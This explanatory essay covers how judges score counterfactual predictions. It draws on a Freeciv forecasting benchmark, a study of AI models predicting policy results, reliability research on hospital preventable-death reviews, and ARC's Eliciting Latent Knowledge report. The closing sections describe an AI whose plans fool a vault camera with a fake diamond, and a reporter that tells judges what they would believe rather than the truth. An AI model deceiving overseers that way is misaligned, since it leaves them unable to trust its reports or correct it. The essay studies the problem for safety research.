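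The models did poorly on these questions. Among the nine models with complete results, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The nine-model average worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead. Overconfidence is a more likely cause than misreading the report, since no model scored worse than 0.032 on questions about the report's contents. For treasuries at the longest horizons, about half of the true values fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts.

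In two pilot studies, the researchers did change the game. In one they switched a civilisation's government to a Republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. They compared a model's original forecast with the one it gave when told of the change, and checked both against what happened in the changed game. In terms of Brier scores,

intervention gain = score of the original forecast − score of the forecast given the change

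Suppose a model gives a 0.4 probability that a treasury will exceed 1,000 gold at turn 90, then raises it to 0.7 when told of the extra 500 gold. If the treasury does exceed 1,000 in the changed game, the two forecasts score 0.36 and 0.09, for a gain of 0.27. If it doesn't, they score 0.16 and 0.49, for a gain of −0.33.

All nine models had a positive average gain in both pilots, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the Republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold, so they tended to adjust in the right direction. For some gold questions, they may only have needed to add 500 to their estimate of the treasury, which takes less causal understanding than working out how a Republic affects a civilisation's growth. Lee and colleagues call the pilots demonstrations and say they lack the statistical power of a full benchmark.

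The researchers also checked whether the wording of a condition alone could change a model's answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when they came with a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the real switch to a Republic, its score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responds to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if".

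That seems right, but 0.360 is a bad score, well above the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. A model can benefit from knowing about a change and still forecast its results badly. Opus 4.5 is not one of the nine models. If its gain for the Republic was similar to theirs, and its 0.360 also refers to the changed game, its original forecasts would have scored between 0.39 and 0.42 there, compared with 0.169 in the unchanged game. The change would have added at least 0.22 to its error, and knowing about the change would have removed only 0.03 to 0.06. A judge who saw only the gain would greatly overrate these forecasts.

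The pilots also differ from the drug case because the forecaster has seen the game only up to turn 60, not how the unchanged version continued. This is like making a prediction about drug B before the patient has taken anything. Participants in the IARPA competition had seen the real course of the game first, so they had the evidence of an actual outcome and the temptation to read too much into it. Showing forecasters the rest of the unchanged game would make the Freeciv questions much more like the drug question.

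### Ten people and a uniform guess

Lee and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people. Ten participants read reports on two worlds and answered 24 questions about numbers of cities, technologies and treasuries. As the study describes them, none of these questions involved a changed game. For each question, participants divided their probability among five ranges of values. The researchers scored the answers with a measure similar to the Brier score but suited to quantities, and lower scores are again better.

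| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Individual participants | 0.171 |
| Average of the ten participants' forecasts | 0.154 |
| Equal probability for all five ranges | 0.152 |

The average participant did worse than someone would have done by giving every range the same chance without reading the report. Averaging the ten forecasts closed most of this gap, but the result was still no better than giving equal chances. The researchers treat the pilot as a check that people can do the task at all, and it can't show much more with only ten members of the general public and two worlds. The participants may never have played Freeciv, and someone who had might do much better.

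If people who scored model forecasts knew as little, their scores would be nearly useless. A judge who thinks an event has a 0.5 chance gives forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 the same score, 0.41. She can't tell a model that forecasts too high from one that forecasts too low, and she prefers a model that always forecasts 0.5 to both. To find out how well real judges do, researchers could show people the models' forecasts for the changed games, ask for scores, and compare the scores with the outcomes. The benchmark already includes the forecasts and outcomes.

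### One run is not enough

Even with a simulator, a single run gives a poor estimate of the score that a forecast deserves. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 in the changed game. One model says 0.7 and another says 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

The first model is better, but in the 70% of runs where the event happens, it scores 0.09 and the second model scores 0.01 (lower is better). Anyone who plays the game once will therefore prefer the worse forecast 70% of the time.

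Playing the same saved game many times with different random numbers fixes this. If the event happens in a fraction f of the runs, a forecast of p has an average score of

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The second term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast closer to f scores better. The forecast of 0.9 can score better only if the event happens in more than 80% of the runs, which becomes less likely as the number of runs grows.

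| Number of runs | Chance that the forecast of 0.9 scores better | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 23% |
| 30 | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |

Lee and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts against such frequencies, but leave this to future work. Their published scores use one run per question. Averaging over thousands of questions also cancels much of the luck, but less than it would if the questions were independent. The questions come from only 11 worlds, and a war that ruins the Komi will change their cities, treasury and technology together.

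Luck also distorts the apparent effect of a change. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.7 with or without the Republic, so the switch has no effect on it. If researchers run each version once, the results will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, and the switch will then seem to have caused or prevented the event. With 100 runs of each version, the event's frequencies in the two versions will typically differ by six or seven percentage points through luck alone.

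The same problem affects any attempt to measure judges. Imagine a judge who knows that the true probability is 0.7 and scores both models accordingly:

| Model's forecast | Judge's score | Score after one run in which the event happens | Score after one run in which it doesn't | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

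Her belief is exactly right, but only the last column shows this. If researchers compare her scores with a single run, she will seem too harsh on both models when the event happens and too lenient when it doesn't, by as much as 0.56.

### A simulated patient

Researchers can do something very close to the drug experiment in software. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) describes a test with Pulse, a physiology simulator, and LiFTER, a separate model that predicts whether battlefield casualties will live or die. The researchers take casualties who die untreated in Pulse and whose deaths LiFTER also predicts. They work backwards through LiFTER's calculations to find a treatment, and a time to give it, that would change its prediction to survival. Then they rerun Pulse with the same patient and injuries, give that treatment at that time, and see whether the patient lives.

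In effect, the model predicts that this patient would have lived on drug B, and somebody then gives her drug B. Every prediction in the test is that the patient would survive, so the success rate needs a comparison. If 85% of these casualties would live after any sensible treatment, a success rate of 85% would show no skill. The test also can't show whether the model underestimates other treatments, because nobody tries the ones the model predicts would fail.

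The answer is also only as accurate as the simulator. If Pulse has the wrong equation for blood loss, it will give the same wrong answer on every run. A doctor who scores LiFTER's predictions by what she knows of real patients could then seem wrong when the error is in Pulse. Likewise, someone who knows a lot about real republics might do worse at Freeciv than someone who has learned the game's rules.

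Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that results from their game carry over to the real world. They compared how 30 models ranked on the Freeciv questions and on ForecastBench, a test that uses real events, and found a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was 0.63 for the shortest horizon but only 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead, which could easily be chance. Because these are ordinary forecasts by AI models, the correlations don't show whether a model that can predict the effects of a Republic in Freeciv can also predict the effects of a real policy, or whether a person who judges one kind of prediction well would judge the other well. Freeciv's players also follow fixed rules, while people often change their behaviour in response to a policy.

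### Forty policies that were really tried

Studies of real policies avoid this problem. Someone who predicts a policy's average effect is making a counterfactual prediction, and a randomised trial can show whether it was right.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked AI models to predict 40 policy findings from economics and social science. It sorted the findings by how well they fit what an informed layperson would expect. One obvious finding is that people use more healthcare after the government expands public health insurance. A counter-intuitive one is that parents picked up their children later after a daycare introduced fines for lateness. The usual explanation is that parents came to see lateness as something they could pay for rather than as a failure to keep their side of a bargain. Ambiguous cases, such as the effect of welfare reform on employment, could plausibly go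 either way.

Four models answered each question ten times under each of five kinds of instruction, which gave 8,000 answers. The question was yes-or-no in 14 cases, and in the other 26 the model had to say whether the policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference.

The models answered 98.7% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but these questions are a weak test because the correct answer was no in at least 13 of the 14 cases. A program that always answered no would have scored at least 93%. On the harder questions, accuracy was 69.3%, and surprise barely affected it.

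| Type of result | Accuracy on the 26 harder questions |
|---|---|
| Obvious | 68.2% |
| Ambiguous | 72.9% |
| Counter-intuitive | 69% |

He nevertheless calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, based on a statistical model in which differences between cases account for 67% of the variation in whether answers are right. But that model includes the three categories separately, so the 67% refers only to differences that the categories leave unexplained. Some cases were much harder for the models than others, mostly for reasons that He's labels don't capture.

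Whether a case is counter-intuitive does seem to matter when models reason before they answer. The table compares the eight counter-intuitive cases with the other 18, using figures calculated from He's averages.

| Instruction | Accuracy on counter-intuitive cases | Accuracy on the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a detailed template of causes and confounders | 85% | 98% |
| Think step by step | 84% | 97% |
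| No guidance | 70% | 73% |
| Answer as an experienced econometrician | 65% | 48% |
| Told that analysts agree the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

With step-by-step reasoning, the models got nearly all of the unsurprising cases right and about a sixth of the surprising ones wrong. The order is reversed in the last two rows, so the overall averages are closer. Telling a model to act as an expert made it less accurate, largely because it said "no significant change" too often. An invented consensus lowered accuracy even more. A person who reads a confident summary of expert opinion before scoring a prediction might be similarly influenced.

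When He took the majority answer from each set of ten repeated answers, accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases rose only from 69% to 71.9%. The models kept making the same mistake, so a panel of ten copies of one AI judge would be scarcely better than a single copy. Accuracy differed greatly between models, however. On the harder questions, GPT-5.2 was right 94.3% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 only 51.7%.

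These results may partly reflect memory, because he chose findings prominent enough that the models had probably read about them in training. He argues that the models weren't simply recalling the answers, because accuracy was unrelated to a study's citation count and was only 39% for the daycare experiment, one of the most famous in the set. But all 40 findings were well known, so any effect of fame on accuracy would be hard to detect. A stricter test would use trials whose results came out after the models' training ended.

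The correct answers are also less certain than in a simulation. Some of the 40 findings come from randomised trials, and others from comparisons between places or periods with different policies, where the outcome without the policy has to be estimated. The models did worst, at 38%, on whether laws that let people carry concealed handguns increase violent crime. The paper counts "increase" as correct but acknowledges that researchers still debate the question, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreement. Even a good trial can miss a real effect. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, it will report no significant change one time in five, and a model that correctly predicted the increase will be marked wrong.

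The labels are also uncertain. He assigned them himself, and when three other people checked them, agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.32). Something that surprises one reader may be obvious to another who knows the subject.

### Correct predictions that sound wrong

A judge who hasn't seen the result may well reject a correct prediction because it is surprising. He tested only AI models, but we can calculate the effect on a person's scores if she fills in the missing outcome from her own beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that daycare fines make parents later. One model gives this a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. She scores the first at 0.65 and the second at 0.17, where lower is better. In the trial, lateness rose, so the correct scores were 0.01 and 0.81.

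This judge needn't be biased or badly calibrated. Suppose she scores two models on ten such questions, and gives the intuitive answer a probability of 0.8 on each. That answer is correct for eight of the ten, so she is perfectly calibrated. One model always gives a probability of 0.9 to the intuitive answer, and the other always gives 0.9 to the correct answer.

| Model | Average score from the judge | Average score deserved |
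|---|---|---|
| Always follows intuition | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Knows the results | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The judge's scores for the first model are exactly right on average, but she ranks it above the second model, which is right about everything. Her calibration keeps her scores right on average for a model that knows no more than she does, but not for one that knows more.

Distrusting surprising predictions is often sensible. Researchers remember the daycare fines because most such policies do roughly what people expect, so a collection of famous findings probably contains more surprises than an ordinary set of policies. If a model has no particular insight, its surprising predictions will usually be wrong.

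The judge can do better if she treats the prediction itself as evidence. How far she should change her mind depends on the model's record on similar questions. Suppose it has picked the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the answer was surprising. If it now picks an answer that she gave a 0.2 chance, she should raise that chance to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Her score for the correct prediction about daycare fines then improves from 0.65 to 0.26. If the model had been right only 60% of the time, she should raise the chance to only 0.27, which would give her a score of 0.59.

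A record of predicted trial results would suit this purpose better than a record of ordinary forecasts, because trial results show the effects of actions. The record should include enough surprising results to show whether the model can predict them, since a model that always followed intuition would have been right on eight of the ten questions above. But trials only test predictions about averages. If a model has an excellent record on drug trials, there is some reason to trust its prediction that 90% of such patients survive on drug B, but less reason to trust its prediction of what drug B would have done for the one patient who died on drug A.

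## Expert reviewers on deaths that might have been prevented

Doctors have made counterfactual predictions about individual patients for decades. After a death in hospital, a reviewer reads the case notes and judges whether the patient would have lived with better care. This is a related task, since the reviewer makes the prediction instead of scoring a model's, but a doctor scoring a model's prediction about the same patient would need the same judgement. Studies of these reviews measure agreement between reviewers, not accuracy, because nobody knows the counterfactual outcome.

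### From the case notes to a number

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, compared two ways of recording the judgement. Their British data came from 22 senior doctors, who made 653 reviews of 191 patients over 65 with respiratory complaints. Their American data covered 111 deaths in hospitals for military veterans. The procedure was much the same in both countries:

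1. Reviewers trained for a day or a day and a half on sample notes. The aim was not to stop them disagreeing but to make sure that they disagreed about medicine and hadn't just misread the form or missed a page.
2. Each reviewer worked through the notes with a form that directed her to particular parts of them.
3. She then said whether the death was preventable, on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not".
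4. Finally, she put the chance that better care would have prevented it on a scale from 0 to 100.

The two scales gave much the same information, with the five categories accounting for about three quarters of the variation in the percentages. Two British reviewers called three deaths definitely preventable but put the chance of preventing them at 5% or less, presumably by mistake. Neither scale was reliable. The intraclass correlation was 0.27 on both scales in Britain and 0.22 or 0.23 in America, so only about a quarter of the variation came from real differences between cases.

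In the British percentages, 9% of the variation came from some reviewers generally giving higher numbers than others, and 64% came from reviewers reacting differently to particular cases and from individual reviewers being inconsistent. Teaching all reviewers the same standard of strictness would therefore remove little of the noise.

This noise would carry over into scores for a model. Suppose a model gives each of these patients a 0.8 chance of surviving with better care, as in the prediction about drug B. A judge's score for that prediction is a linear function of her belief about the patient's chance, so the scores have the same reliability as the beliefs, about 0.27. A quarter of the British estimates were 3% or lower, and a quarter were 28% or higher. A judge who believed 3% would give the model a score of 0.62, while one who believed 28% would give it 0.47.

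Manaseki-Holland and colleagues also doubt that the percentages are probabilities. They accept that reviewers can roughly rank deaths, so that one rated 40% was probably more preventable than one rated 10%. But they know of no evidence that better care would have saved 40 out of 100 patients rated 40%. If it would have saved only 15, a judge who believes 40% gives the model's prediction 0.40 when it should get 0.55 on average.

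### The 2001 study and its critics

The American data came from a study that Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published in 2001, during a public argument about medical error. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, had estimated that errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Hayward and Hofer wanted to know what reviewers mean when they call a death preventable. According to the news account *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), 14 internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals.

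Reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, according to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). With the best care, only an estimated 0.5% of the patients would have survived for three months with their minds intact. That is about half a patient out of 111, because the estimate comes from a statistical model that combines the reviews and allows for disagreement between reviewers, not from a simple count.

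Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, attacked the study. Lucian Leape had helped to write the Institute of Medicine's report, and he made several objections:

- Elderly veterans at seven hospitals are a poor basis for national estimates.
- Only 62 patients had more than one review, and only 29 had more than two.
- The 6% amounts to about seven patients, so the estimate of three-month survival rests on those seven.
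- The number of reviews per patient ran from one to 14, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.
- Two Harvard statisticians whom Leape consulted objected to the way the study converted its results back from log-odds, and said that its confidence intervals ignored the luck involved in which patients and reviewers it happened to include.
- Some reviewers may have wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that errors kill fewer people than the public had been told.

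The small sample is the most damaging of these objections. The unusual choice of patients is less damaging, at least as an explanation of the low figure, because Manaseki-Holland and colleagues say the sample contained extra patients who had suffered possibly preventable harm, which should have raised the rate. The charge of bias is hard to assess. Reviewers finished in the late 1990s, probably before the Institute of Medicine's report made the large numbers famous, but a Harvard study had made similar claims in 1991.

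Leape also thought the three-month figure was irrelevant, because hospitals study errors to protect future patients, whatever the prospects of the patient who died. He noted that 6% was close to the 8% in the Harvard study.

Hayward replied in Patient Safety Alert that the results were accurate and fairly reported. He said the study had begun long before the Institute's report, and that he and Hofer had no hidden agenda. He agreed that hospitals have serious quality problems, and said that a short life expectancy doesn't make an error unimportant. But he thought many of the "errors" were differences of opinion about hard decisions in very sick patients. He defended the study in general terms and did not answer the objections about sample size and statistics.

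### Four reviewers for every death

A later Canadian study avoided several of the problems Leape had raised. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) examined all 480 deaths at The Ottawa Hospital over three months. Four of 13 doctors, assigned at random, reviewed each death. They read an abstract of the record rather than the full notes. A doctor and a nurse had each summarised the record, and another doctor had combined the two summaries into the abstract. It listed care that could have been better but included no judgement of whether the care had been appropriate.

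Each reviewer then rated, from 0 to 100, the probability that standard care would have kept the patient alive until discharge. The average rating was 5.7, and 80% of the ratings were 0. Reviewers agreed that most deaths could not have been prevented but rarely agreed on which ones could have been, so the reliability of a single reviewer was only 0.14.

The researchers used latent class analysis, which sorts cases by the pattern of their ratings when nobody knows the truth, and found two groups.

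| Reviewer's rating | "Possibly preventable" group (8.4% of deaths) | "Nonpreventable" group (91.6% of deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 50% | 97% |
| 26 to 50 | 25% | 2% |
| 51 to 100 | 25% | 0.6% |

Even in the first group, half of the ratings were in the lowest band. If every rating had been at the top of its band, the group's average would still have been 47, so the typical reviewer did not think these patients would probably have lived.

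Kobewka and colleagues report that a single reviewer has a sensitivity of 25%, meaning a 25% chance of giving a rating above 50 to a death that the model has put in the first group. This can differ from the share of preventable deaths that she detects. If all 13 doctors had overlooked the same kind of mistake, the deaths it caused would be in the second group, and the sensitivity would be no lower. The size of the first group is also uncertain. *Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals*, an earlier thesis on the same 480 deaths, put it at 6.2%, with a margin of error from 0 to 15.2%.

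The model assigned 31 deaths to the first group. For five of them, at least half of the reviewers thought the patient would probably have been alive three months later with good care, and in four of those cases the hospital could have acted differently. Four deaths out of 480 is 0.8%, not far from the 0.5% that Leape refused to believe. The sampling was much better this time but covered only one hospital. The two results could also share an error, because both depend on doctors' opinions of what would have happened.

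### Why rare events look common

Unreliable reviewers tend to overcount preventable deaths, because most deaths are not preventable and reviewers will wrongly flag some of those. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deaths (5%) were preventable, and a reviewer detects 70% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The reviewer would then report 130 preventable deaths (13%), of which 35 were preventable and 95 were not.

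| | Deaths | Flagged as preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable | 50 | 35 |
| Not preventable | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 |

The reviewer flags 13% of deaths as preventable, more than twice the true rate, and only 27% of the deaths she flags were preventable. If half of the deaths had been preventable, the same reviewer would have flagged only 40% of deaths, and 88% of those would have been preventable.

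Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) studied this problem with published data and simulations in *Overestimating Outcome Rates*. Most American estimates rely on one to three reviewers per death. Hayward and colleagues found that even a majority vote among three reviewers could produce a rate 50% to 100% higher than using, say, 50 reviewers per death. Statistical corrections can remove much of the excess without so many reviews.

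In the British data, reviewers chose "probably yes" or "definitely yes" in 9.3% of reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the effects of noise and of strict or lenient reviewers, less than 1% of deaths remained in those categories. This means the average reviewer would have judged hardly any of the deaths more likely preventable than not.

Better care could still have saved more than 1% of the patients. The average British estimate was 17.5%. If such estimates were true probabilities, better care would have saved about 33 of the 191 patients, even if nobody could identify one who would probably have lived. Counting only the deaths with estimates above 50% would miss all 33. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn against adding up the estimates because they may not be probabilities, but the same doubt applies to the 50% threshold.

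*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) pooled eight studies of 12,503 deaths. Doctors had judged 3.1% of the deaths preventable. That rate would mean about 22,000 preventable deaths a year in American hospitals, half of the Institute of Medicine's lower estimate. The figure could be too high if doctors wrongly judged some deaths preventable. It could also be too low, because it leaves out patients who would have had a smaller but real chance of surviving with better care.

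### What more reviewers can fix

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging removes them. For n reviewers with a single-review reliability of r, the standard formula is

reliability of the average = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.25, four reviewers give a reliability of 0.57 and twelve give 0.80, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest for a decision about one death. With Ottawa's 0.14, it would take 25 reviewers to reach 0.80. (Kobewka and colleagues report 0.68 for the average of their four reviewers. The formula gives 0.39, so their two figures don't fit together.)

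Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for single reviews of deaths. They calculated that, at a kappa of 0.35, a high-stakes decision would need eight to 17 reviews of the same case. Noise averages out when hospitals are compared over many patients, but they estimated that this would still take 200 to 300 reviews per hospital. The British government had planned to rank hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year, which would be enough for ten hospitals at most. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, judged the plan unsuitable, partly because they questioned whether reviewers can tell if any one death was avoidable.

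Averaging reviewers' judgments doesn't remove mistakes they share, such as hindsight bias. In the example of 1,000 deaths, the 95 false alarms could arise in two ways. Each reviewer might flag a random 10% of the deaths that weren't preventable. Or 100 of those deaths might look preventable to everyone, perhaps because all the reviewers overrate the same treatment. Suppose each reviewer flags 70 of those 100 and 25 of the other 850. A single reviewer flags 130 deaths in both cases, but a majority vote gives very different results.

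| Number of reviewers voting | Deaths flagged, independent errors | Share of flags that are right | Deaths flagged, shared error | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 27% | 13.0% | 27% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 60% | 12.0% | 33% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 84% | 12.6% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 100% | 15.0% | 33% |

Five reviewers are enough to report the right rate when their errors are independent, but when they share the error, adding reviewers makes the panel more confident in a rate that ends up three times too high. The panel can't tell from its votes whether the patients it agrees on are the 50 or the 100.

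Shared errors are quite plausible in these studies. All of the Ottawa reviewers knew that the patient had died, and Kobewka and colleagues expect hindsight to have raised their ratings. All four reviewers of a death also read the same abstract, so they would have shared any mistake in it. Ratings can also depend on whether reviewers are internal or external. *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity*, a review of studies of mothers who became dangerously ill, describes a study in which external reviewers judged 55% of severe haemorrhages preventable and internal reviewers 22%. Either group could be wrong, and adding internal reviewers would only have given a more precise estimate of what internal reviewers think.

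### Talking it over

Discussion might help reviewers agree, since one may have noticed something that another missed. Researchers tested this with 13 doctors who made 741 reviews of 95 patients, all of whom had suffered serious harm in hospital, such as kidney failure. Each doctor first judged alone how far medical care had caused the harm and how good the care had been. The doctors then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the case again.

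| Judgement | Compared with | Reliability before discussion | Reliability after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the harm | Partner | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the harm | Doctors in other pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care | Partner | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care | Doctors in other pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After discussing a case, partners agreed much more closely with each other, but hardly more with anyone else. If discussion had mainly brought out facts in the record, different pairs should have moved towards the same answer. Even before discussing a case, partners agreed more than doctors who were not partners, probably because they had learned each other's habits on earlier cases.

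These figures suggest that hospitals would do better to keep reviewers apart. For two doctors whose ratings correlate at w with each other and at b with those of other pairs, the averages of two such pairs correlate at

2b / (1 + w)

assuming that all the ratings vary equally. On whether care caused the harm, this gives 0.47 for partners who have talked. Two doctors who have never worked together correlate at 0.36 with each other as well as with everyone else, which gives 0.53. For quality of care, the figures are 0.22 and 0.25. The differences are small, but the doctors who don't talk also save the time. A hospital that measured only the agreement between partners would conclude that discussion had been a great success.

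### When doctors rate a model's prediction

When a doctor rates an AI system's prediction about a treatment the patient never had, the rating again shows only whether the prediction fits medical opinion. If doctors think the predicted event is rare, they can even give better scores to a model that has learned nothing.

A model could give every patient a zero chance of surviving with better care, without reading any charts. A reviewer who puts a patient's chance at q should give this prediction a score of q. Based on the Ottawa ratings, the model's average score would therefore be 0.057, close to a perfect 0.

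Now suppose better care would have saved all 40 or so patients in the "possibly preventable" group and nobody else, and a second model correctly gives those patients a chance of 1 and everyone else 0. The two models differ only on those 40 or so patients, for whom the reviewers' average belief was at most 0.47.

| Model | Average score from the reviewers on the 40 patients | Score deserved on the 40 patients |
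|---|---|---|
| Always predicts death | At most 0.47 | 1 |
| Right about everyone | At least 0.53 | 0 |

The reviewers would prefer the useless model, however many of them there were.

Since reviewers seem better at ranking deaths than at assigning numbers to them, researchers could instead check whether the reviewers' ratings put pairs of patients in the same order as a model does. The second model would do well, since the patients it picks out have higher ratings on average, while the first would do no better than guessing because it gives everyone the same chance. But a model that found preventable deaths doctors overlook would still score lower than one that reproduced their opinions.

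## Outcomes that people cannot read correctly

The Ottawa reviewers might have been wrong about whether better care would have saved a patient, but they knew the patient had died. Sometimes, though, a judge misreads the actual outcome before she considers a counterfactual one.

People can misread an outcome for three reasons. The record may be wrong, as with the Californian health records that missed 19% of deaths. The outcome may be too complex or too delayed to assess, as when someone has ten minutes to decide whether a long program works. Or the prediction may be worded so that the same outcome could count as right or wrong. Suppose the patient who died on drug A would have left hospital on drug B and lived for another two months. A prediction that she would have survived is right if survival means leaving hospital, but wrong if it means living for three months. The model's prediction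 of 0.8 would have a squared error of 0.04 under the first definition and 0.64 under the second.

The evidence here comes from related tasks, in which people and AI systems check answers, programs and reported results. The researchers often know the truth, but nobody in these tasks scores a model's counterfactual prediction.

### Predicting the record

A wrong record can change which prediction gets the best score. Suppose each patient in a group has a 0.9 chance of dying, and the hospital's record misses 19% of deaths but never lists a living patient as dead. The record will show a death for 0.9 × 0.81 = 73% of the group.

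| Predicted chance of death | Average Brier score against the record | Average Brier score against the actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The first prediction is right about the patients, but the second scores better because it matches the record. Anyone who used these scores to choose or train a model would end up with one that predicts what gets recorded rather than what happens to patients.

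### The diamond and the camera

In the hospital, the model had no influence on the record. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, consider an AI system whose plans can change what the record shows. They imagine that it guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery:

1. A model takes the camera's video so far and a possible plan for operating the machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next.
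2. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the results look good.
3. The system searches for a plan whose predicted video people would approve, and carries it out.

The system carries out only one of the plans it considers, so its predictions for the others are counterfactual. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room. The predicted video would look fine, and it would accurately predict what the camera would show.

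To get the video right, though, the model must have worked out that something would happen to the diamond or the camera. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, meaning facts that the model uses in its calculations but that don't appear in its output. They would like to add a "reporter" to the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train one is on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer hard questions truthfully. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training:

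- A direct translator takes what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

In the simple cases people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers. When a plan fools people, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. Training can't correct the simulator, because the person who marks its answers has been fooled too. If a few training labels are wrong for this reason, they favour the simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

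### Twenty bad plans in a thousand

Suppose the system carries out 1,000 plans over several years. The camera shows a safe diamond after 970 of them, but in 20 of those cases the diamond is gone. The other 30 plans fail, and the camera shows it. A judge who sees only the camera footage grades both reporters.

| Reporter | Plans it reports as safe | Answers the judge marks right | Answers that are right |
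|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 950 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Human simulator | 970 | 1,000 | 980 |

The judge prefers the wrong reporter, the simulator, over the translator. Even if she could leave out the 20 plans that fool her, the two would only tie, each with 980 right answers out of 980. She can't put the translator ahead by marking differently, because the simulator already gives exactly the answers she would give.

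More trials would reduce the random error in her estimates, as repeated runs do in a simulation, but would not reveal the 20. From 1,000 plans, she would estimate that 97% succeed, with a 95% range from 95.9% to 98.1%. From 100,000 plans, the range would shrink to between 96.9% and 97.1%. The true rate is 95%, so the extra plans would make her more confident in a wrong estimate.

She needs evidence that doesn't come from the camera. If someone opened the vault after each of 50 randomly chosen plans that looked good, they would have a 66% chance of finding at least one theft. With 150 plans, the chance would be 97%. This check works only if the inspector can recognise a fake diamond, and only for plans that the system has carried out. Nobody can inspect the vault after a plan that the system rejected, just as nobody can examine the patient after drug B.

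### Proposed answers and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a conceivable case in which the training would still produce a bad reporter. One plausible case is enough to reject a proposal. The Alignment Research Center also invited proposals from the public in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and spent $274,000 on 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions. The table includes ideas from both sources.

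| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person who planned a trick label the result | The planner knows what a viewer would miss | The reporter imitates a more careful viewer, who still misses what no human could think of |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People can label harder cases correctly | The model learns faster than the assistants can explain |
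| Reward answers that differ between situations that look alike on camera | The human simulator gives the same answer for both | The reporter varies its answers at random |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | The answers carry a code that is useful to the second AI but untrue |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the world has barely changed | The human simulator's answer flips once a trick becomes too fast for the camera | Small changes in the model's internal numbers may stand for large changes in the world |

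Since one imagined failure is enough to reject a proposal, a rejected proposal might still work on every model that anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues accept this. They worry that a method that works only while people can keep up with AI systems would fail soon after people no longer can, leaving little time to find another.

Charlie Steiner raised a different objection, about the question put to the reporter, in the online discussion of the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*. He argued that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people think about diamonds, so a powerful search could find cases where the human concept breaks down. The centre's researchers replied that they were interested in clearer cases, such as a thief using technology that nobody understands, where people still understand what it means for the diamond to be gone. This reply seems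 right for a diamond and for a patient's death, but it is less convincing for predictions about whether a policy would have made a country more stable, because people disagree about what "more stable" means even when nobody has tampered with anything.

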